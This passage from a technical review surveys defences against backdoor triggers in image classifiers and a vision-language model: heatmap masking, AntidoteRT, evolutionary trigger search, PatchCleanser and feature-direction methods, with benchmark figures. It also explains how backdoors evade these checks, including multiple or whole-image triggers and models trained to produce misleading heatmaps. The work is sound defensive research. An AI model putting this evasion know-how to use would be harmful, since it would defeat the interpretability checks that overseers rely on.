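*BackdoorVLM* (November 2025) shows similar maps for LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model, after it was trained to refuse to answer when the trigger is present. The map concentrated sharply on a pasted trigger but was spread out when the trigger was blended into the whole image. These maps cover only two photographs, but the benchmark's success rates suggest that the difference matters, because the blended trigger was also easier to train in. At a poison ratio of about 1%, the blended trigger caused a refusal in 97.3% of cases and the pasted one in none. The pasted trigger needed a ratio of 5% to reach 99.3%.

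### Covering the highest-scoring region

If the heatmap peaks on the trigger, covering the peak should disable the backdoor. Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, proposed a defence that works in four steps:

1. Run the model and compute a heatmap for the class it predicts.
2. Average the map over a sliding window and find the window with the highest value.
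3. Cover that window with a black square.
4. Run the model again and use the new answer.

The heatmap was Grad-CAM for CNNs and, for vision transformers, a version of attention rollout that weights attention by the gradient of the class score. The trigger and the cover were both 30 by 30 pixel squares. The attack was hard to trace because the poisoned training images looked normal, had correct labels and didn't show the trigger.

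*A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks*, a later version of the work, by Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues, gives these results on ImageNet, in percent. The targeted ASR covers images from one class only and is averaged over ten pairs of original and target class.

| Model | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
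| VGG16 | 55.0 | 49.0 | 71.6 | 59.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 41.8 | 42.6 | 66.7 | 55.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 34.8 | 37.2 | 73.9 | 63.5 |
| ViT-Base | 61.4 | 16.4 | 79.0 | 76.9 |
| PatchConv | 38.4 | 14.4 | 80.3 | 76.0 |
| CaiT | 81.6 | 31.0 | 81.7 | 74.2 |

Covering the highest-scoring region removed most of the attack's success on the three models that use attention, and little or none on the three ordinary CNNs. On the CNNs, that region often missed the trigger even though the trigger had changed the model's answer.

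The defence lowers clean accuracy because it covers the highest-scoring region of every image, and on a clean image that region usually contains the best evidence for the right answer. ViT-Base lost 2.1 percentage points and CaiT lost 7.5. The loss for CaiT may be larger, since the 2022 version gives its accuracy as 85.3% before the defence and the same 74.2% afterwards.

Subramanya and colleagues attribute the contrast to the difference between transformers and CNNs. But covering the trigger also worked on PatchConv, which is mostly a CNN with an attention layer instead of the usual averaging at the end. The kind of heatmap may therefore matter more than how the model processes the image. A Grad-CAM map of the attacker's class shows only what raises that class's score, so it can miss a trigger that works partly by lowering the correct class's score.

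Grad-CAM finds triggers in some CNNs. Februus, a defence from 2020, removes every region above a Grad-CAM threshold and fills the gap with generated pixels. In *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2024) tested it on three CNNs trained on images containing the trigger. Februus cut the ASR from 99.2% to 0.5% on a traffic-sign model and from 99.4% to 3.5% on a face recognition model. On a second face model, with a larger trigger, 92.8% of attacks still succeeded because Februus left enough of the trigger in place. Februus also reduced clean accuracy on traffic signs from almost 100% to 77%.

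Subramanya and colleagues tried square covers from 10 to 70 pixels wide, and all of them lowered the ASR. The 30-pixel cover, which was as wide as the trigger, worked best. The defender therefore needs only a rough idea of the trigger's size.

Training can reduce the accuracy lost to the defence. When Subramanya and colleagues also covered the most important region of images during training, ViT-Base learned to rely on more of each picture. With the defence on, its accuracy on the attacked classes rose from 73.2% to 76.4%, and the ASR fell from 16.4% to 12.6%. A variant that drops the covered squares from the model's input reached 82.7% accuracy and an 8.0% ASR. However, this variant's figures are consistent with a test on 300 images, and the others with a test on 500, so its test may have covered fewer pairs of classes.

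### Comparing misclassified and correctly classified images

A single heatmap shows everything the model relied on in an image, including both the object and the trigger. Averaging the heatmaps of many images can separate the two. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *AntidoteRT*, assume that the defender has a correctly labeled test set in which some images contain the trigger. If the backdoored model is highly accurate on clean images, most of the images it misclassifies will contain the trigger.

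The defence first learns rules that distinguish misclassified from correctly classified images by the values of units near the end of the network. It then averages the heatmaps of the misclassified images that match a rule, and separately those of all correctly classified images. Write H_m and H_c for the two averages. After scaling each so that its values add up to one, the defender subtracts them:

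Δ = H_m / ΣH_m − H_c / ΣH_c.

Pixels in the middle of the frame, where most objects are, have high values in both averages, which largely cancel out, while pixels in the trigger have high values only in the first. The pixels with the largest Δ form a mask. At test time, the defence sets these pixels to zero in any image that matches the rule and runs the model again.

Usman and colleagues tested this on small CNNs with a white square in the bottom right corner as the trigger. The table shows the percentage of triggered images that the defence detected and the percentage that the model classified correctly in the end. "Many" and "few" refer to how many triggered images the defender had, for example 1,250 and 50 on MNIST.

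| Dataset | Detected, many | Correct, many | Detected, few | Correct, few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 86.5 | 85.8 | 54.2 | 31.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.1 | 62.3 | 75.8 | 47.8 |
| GTSRB | 95.4 | 93.5 | 91.8 | 70.6 |

Even perfect covering of the detected images would raise the CIFAR-10 figure from 62.3% to only about 68% (0.83 × 0.82), because the model classifies only 82.2% of clean images correctly. Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points on any dataset, because the defence covers only images it has flagged.

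The test also favoured the defence, because the trigger was always in the same corner and one mask could serve for every image. If the trigger moved from image to image, its contribution to the average would spread over the frame, and the mask would cover the wrong pixels in most images. Usman and colleagues compare their defence with other defences, but not with a mask made from H_m alone, so it is unclear how much the subtraction helps.

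### Using the heatmap to start a search

Zhou and colleagues don't rely on the heatmap to outline the trigger. They use Grad-CAM only to choose an area in which to search, by taking the region with values above 0.7 and enlarging its bounding box. An evolutionary algorithm then starts with 40 random rectangles, combines and varies them, and keeps the better ones for up to 100 rounds. The score of a rectangle is

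1000·c + 1000·f − s²/S,

where

- c is 1 if covering the rectangle changes the model's answer and 0 otherwise,
- f is the share of ten clean images that change to the suspicious image's label when the defender pastes the rectangle onto them,
- s is the rectangle's area and S the area of the whole image, in pixels.

The last term favours small rectangles. If pasting the best rectangle changes the model's answer on more than half of the clean images, the defence rejects the image as triggered. A trigger can change the answer in this way, but a dog's head pasted onto a photograph of a truck usually doesn't make the model answer "dog", even though it may be the most important part of the photograph it came from.

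This test reduced the ASR to 0% on two models and 0.7% on the third, and clean accuracy fell by less than one point. Rejecting an image doesn't recover the right answer, but Zhou and colleagues do this in a second stage. They paste the extracted trigger onto two clean images per class and briefly retrain the model with the correct labels. The ASR was then 0% on all three models.

The search requires far more computation than a heatmap. Scoring one rectangle takes eleven runs of the model, so each round takes about 440 runs and all 100 rounds take about 44,000. Most searches should end much earlier, because the algorithm stops when its best score no longer improves.

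### Multiple and spread-out triggers

Suppose that an image contains k copies of a trigger, and each copy alone succeeds with probability a. If the defender covers j of them, the attack still succeeds with a probability of about

1 − (1 − a)^(k − j).

When a is 0.99, one remaining copy is enough. Covering has to find every trigger, while rejecting the image requires finding only one. Zhou and colleagues pasted several triggers onto the images for one of their face recognition models and measured the ASR, in percent, after different defences:

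| Defence | Use of a heatmap | 1 trigger | 2 triggers | 3 triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Februus | decides what to remove | 3.5 | 28.5 | 50.9 |
| Zhou and colleagues | narrows the search | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Neural Cleanse | none | 6.5 | 21.0 | 41.2 |
| STRIP | none | 15.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Februus misses a single trigger about 3.5% of the time. If it missed each of three triggers independently at that rate, about 10% of attacks would survive, but half of all attacks did. So other triggers must make each one harder to find. One likely reason is the fixed threshold, which drops any trigger that scores well below the strongest. Saturation may also shrink the gradient at each trigger.

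A masking map has the same weakness, since it covers one region at a time. The search by Zhou and colleagues avoids this problem because the term f in its score measures the effect of pasting a rectangle onto clean images. This effect shows up even if covering the rectangle changes nothing.

Covering also fails against a trigger that extends over the whole image, because the defender can't cover all of it without covering the picture. Subramanya and colleagues tested their defence against WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the entire image. Their square covers 1.8% of the image. Placing it with the heatmap lowered the ASR from 41.8% to 36.0%, while placing it at random lowered it to 39.6%. The difference of 3.6 points is perhaps 18 of 500 images.

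Usman and colleagues got a similar result with a trigger that gives the whole picture the colours of a sunset. Their rules still detected 88.3% of the triggered images, but the model classified only 4.6% correctly after covering.

Zhou and colleagues didn't test their search on whole-image triggers, and its scoring formula suggests that it would miss them on larger images. A rectangle that covers a fraction r of the image receives a penalty of r²S and a reward of at most 2,000. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, any rectangle that covers more than 20% of the image therefore gets a negative score. The method treats an image as clean when no rectangle scores above zero, so it would miss a trigger that works only over a larger area. Their retraining step did remove four attacks with whole-image or image-specific triggers, but they generated the triggered images for that test themselves, which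 skipped the harder step of finding the trigger.

These tests date from 2022 to 2024 and involve only image classifiers. *BackdoorVLM* shows that patch triggers can stand out in the heatmaps of a vision-language model, but it leaves defences to future work, so it doesn't show how often covering the trigger would work on such a model.

### Triggers as a test of heatmaps

Researchers also use the relationship in reverse, and judge a heatmap by how well it matches the outline of a known trigger.

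Ya, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark*, examined a test of this kind from 2021. It scores a heatmap by its overlap with the trigger, divided by the area that the two cover together. In their corrected version, the number of selected heatmap pixels always equals the number of trigger pixels, M. If k of the pixels coincide, the score is

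k / (2M − k),

so a map that finds six of nine trigger pixels scores 6/12, or 0.5.

The details of the scoring made a large difference. The original test used a fixed threshold and drew a box around the selected pixels. It ranked LIME, which fits a simple model to the effects of hiding parts of the image, near the bottom of seven methods. The corrected version ranked it first. These are the corrected scores for a square trigger in the bottom right corner, on ResNet-18:

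| Heatmap | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Occlusion | 0.885 | 0.739 |
| Feature ablation | 0.494 | 0.423 |
| Input gradient | 0.212 | 0.344 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The three methods that hide parts of the image did best. Grad-CAM scored zero, but a defender could still succeed with it by using a larger cover. Its grid is so coarse that the highest pixels of the enlarged map will rarely coincide with a tiny square, even if the map peaks in the right part of the image.

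Ya and colleagues' more basic objection is that the test assumes the model responds to the trigger its maker planted and nothing else. They generated 1,000 other patterns that push a backdoored model towards the attacker's class, and many were far from the original trigger but worked better than it did. A model may also have learned only part of the trigger. If it responds to just one corner of a square trigger, the test gives a low score to a heatmap that correctly highlights only that corner.

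When Ya and colleagues repeated the test with three of the generated patterns on each dataset, the ranking changed. On GTSRB, LIME's average rank worsened from 1.25 to 3, and feature ablation's improved from 2.75 to 1.33. Their conclusion that the test is unreliable seems right, but some of these patterns may be unrelated to the backdoor. Brown and colleagues showed with their toaster patch that clean models respond to such patterns too.

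Their remedy is to train the model to ignore everything except the original trigger. This made the remaining effective patterns lie much closer to the trigger, but lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.7% to 78.3%. On the new models, LIME, occlusion and feature ablation ranked first, second and third on both datasets, as they had in the corrected test on ordinary backdoored models. The objection therefore casts more doubt on the exact scores than on the finding that masking methods locate small triggers best.

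The result also means that finding and covering one trigger in an image doesn't make the model safe if the model responds to other patterns as well.

### When the heatmap looks normal

A model's maker can also interfere with the heatmap. *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System* (Fang and Choromanska, 2022) showed that a model can learn to produce a misleading map whenever a certain pattern is present. On clean images, the maps correctly highlighted the bird or the diseased area. On images with the pattern, the peak moved to the edge or another irrelevant part of the image, while the model's answer usually stayed the same. This worked for Grad-CAM, the input gradient and a third method that needs no gradient, and a single model could produce misleading maps with all three. Four standard backdoor defences failed to detect the attack.

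These experiments show that training can change a model's heatmap without changing its answer, so the heatmap need not reflect how the model reached that answer. They don't show a model misclassifying an image with the cause hidden from the heatmap, because the pattern they used didn't change the answer. Changing the heatmap this way requires control over training that only a model supplier has.

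A heatmap can miss a trigger even if nobody has tampered with the heatmap, as Subramanya and colleagues found with their CNNs. Backdoored models also usually produce normal heatmaps on images without the trigger, so a normal heatmap hardly changes the odds that a model is clean. A suspicious heatmap is more informative, because a peak on an empty corner or a sticker gives the defender something specific to cover or paste elsewhere.

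### Defences that do not need a heatmap

In *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) train a model to resist adversarial patches. Their attack optimizes the patch's pixels and moves the patch a short distance whenever this raises the loss. They then train the model on the attacked images with the correct labels. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, this made models much more robust to such patches without lowering accuracy on clean images.

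The method's main drawback is the computation needed to run the attack repeatedly as the model changes. It also doesn't guarantee protection against patches that are larger or made in another way. And it doesn't address backdoors, because a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't include it in the training images with the right labels.

*PatchCleanser* (2022), by Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, does give a guarantee. It uses a set of masks large enough and close enough together that, wherever a patch of a given size is, at least one mask covers it completely. The defence needs no retraining:

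1. Classify the image once with each mask. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, take each mask that gave a minority answer, and classify the image with that mask and every other mask in turn.
3. If all of these answers agree with the minority answer, return it. If no minority answer passes, return the majority answer.

The guarantee holds for any image that the model classifies correctly under every pair of masks when no patch is present. If mask m covers the patch, the attacked image with m applied is identical to the clean image with m applied, so every pair that includes m gives the right answer. A wrong minority answer therefore always fails in step 3, when the defence adds m. If the right answer is in the minority, it passes when the defence tests m itself.

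Xiang and colleagues could guarantee the right answer on 62.1% of ImageNet photographs against a square patch covering up to 2% of the image, at any position. Accuracy on images without a patch was 83.9%. With 36 masks, classifying an ordinary image takes 36 runs of the model, and checking the guarantee takes 666. The defender must also assume a maximum patch size, and a larger patch requires larger masks, which hide more of the object.

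The argument doesn't depend on what the patch looks like, so in principle it also applies to a backdoor trigger that fits under one mask, provided the backdoored model classifies the masked clean images correctly. The guarantee would not hold for two triggers far apart or for one that covers the whole image, and covering by heatmap also fails in those cases.

Neural Cleanse and STRIP, the other two defences in the table of multiple triggers, look for the backdoor's effect. Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that makes the model give images of all classes the same label. STRIP blends the suspicious image with clean ones and checks whether the model's answer stays the same. Both can work well, but neither is dependable. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, STRIP caught almost every image with two or three triggers. Usman and colleagues found that it detected 89% of triggered images on CIFAR-10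 but none on GTSRB, and Subramanya and colleagues found that it separated triggered from clean images poorly on ImageNet.

A defender can also look for the trigger in the model's internal features. An attacker could compare positions by the average shift that a trigger causes in a vision transformer's features, and this shift also gives the defender a trigger direction. The defender can measure how far a new image's features lie along this direction, then either reject the image or remove that component before the model continues. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger's position, so this could work for a trigger spread over the whole image. Usman and colleagues' rules, which also use internal values, detected most of the sunset images that covering couldn't repair.

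But the defender needs images that contain the trigger, or a good reconstruction of it, to compute the direction. A single direction is also too simple if the trigger affects different images in different ways. Removing the direction can lower clean accuracy if the model also uses it to recognise ordinary objects.
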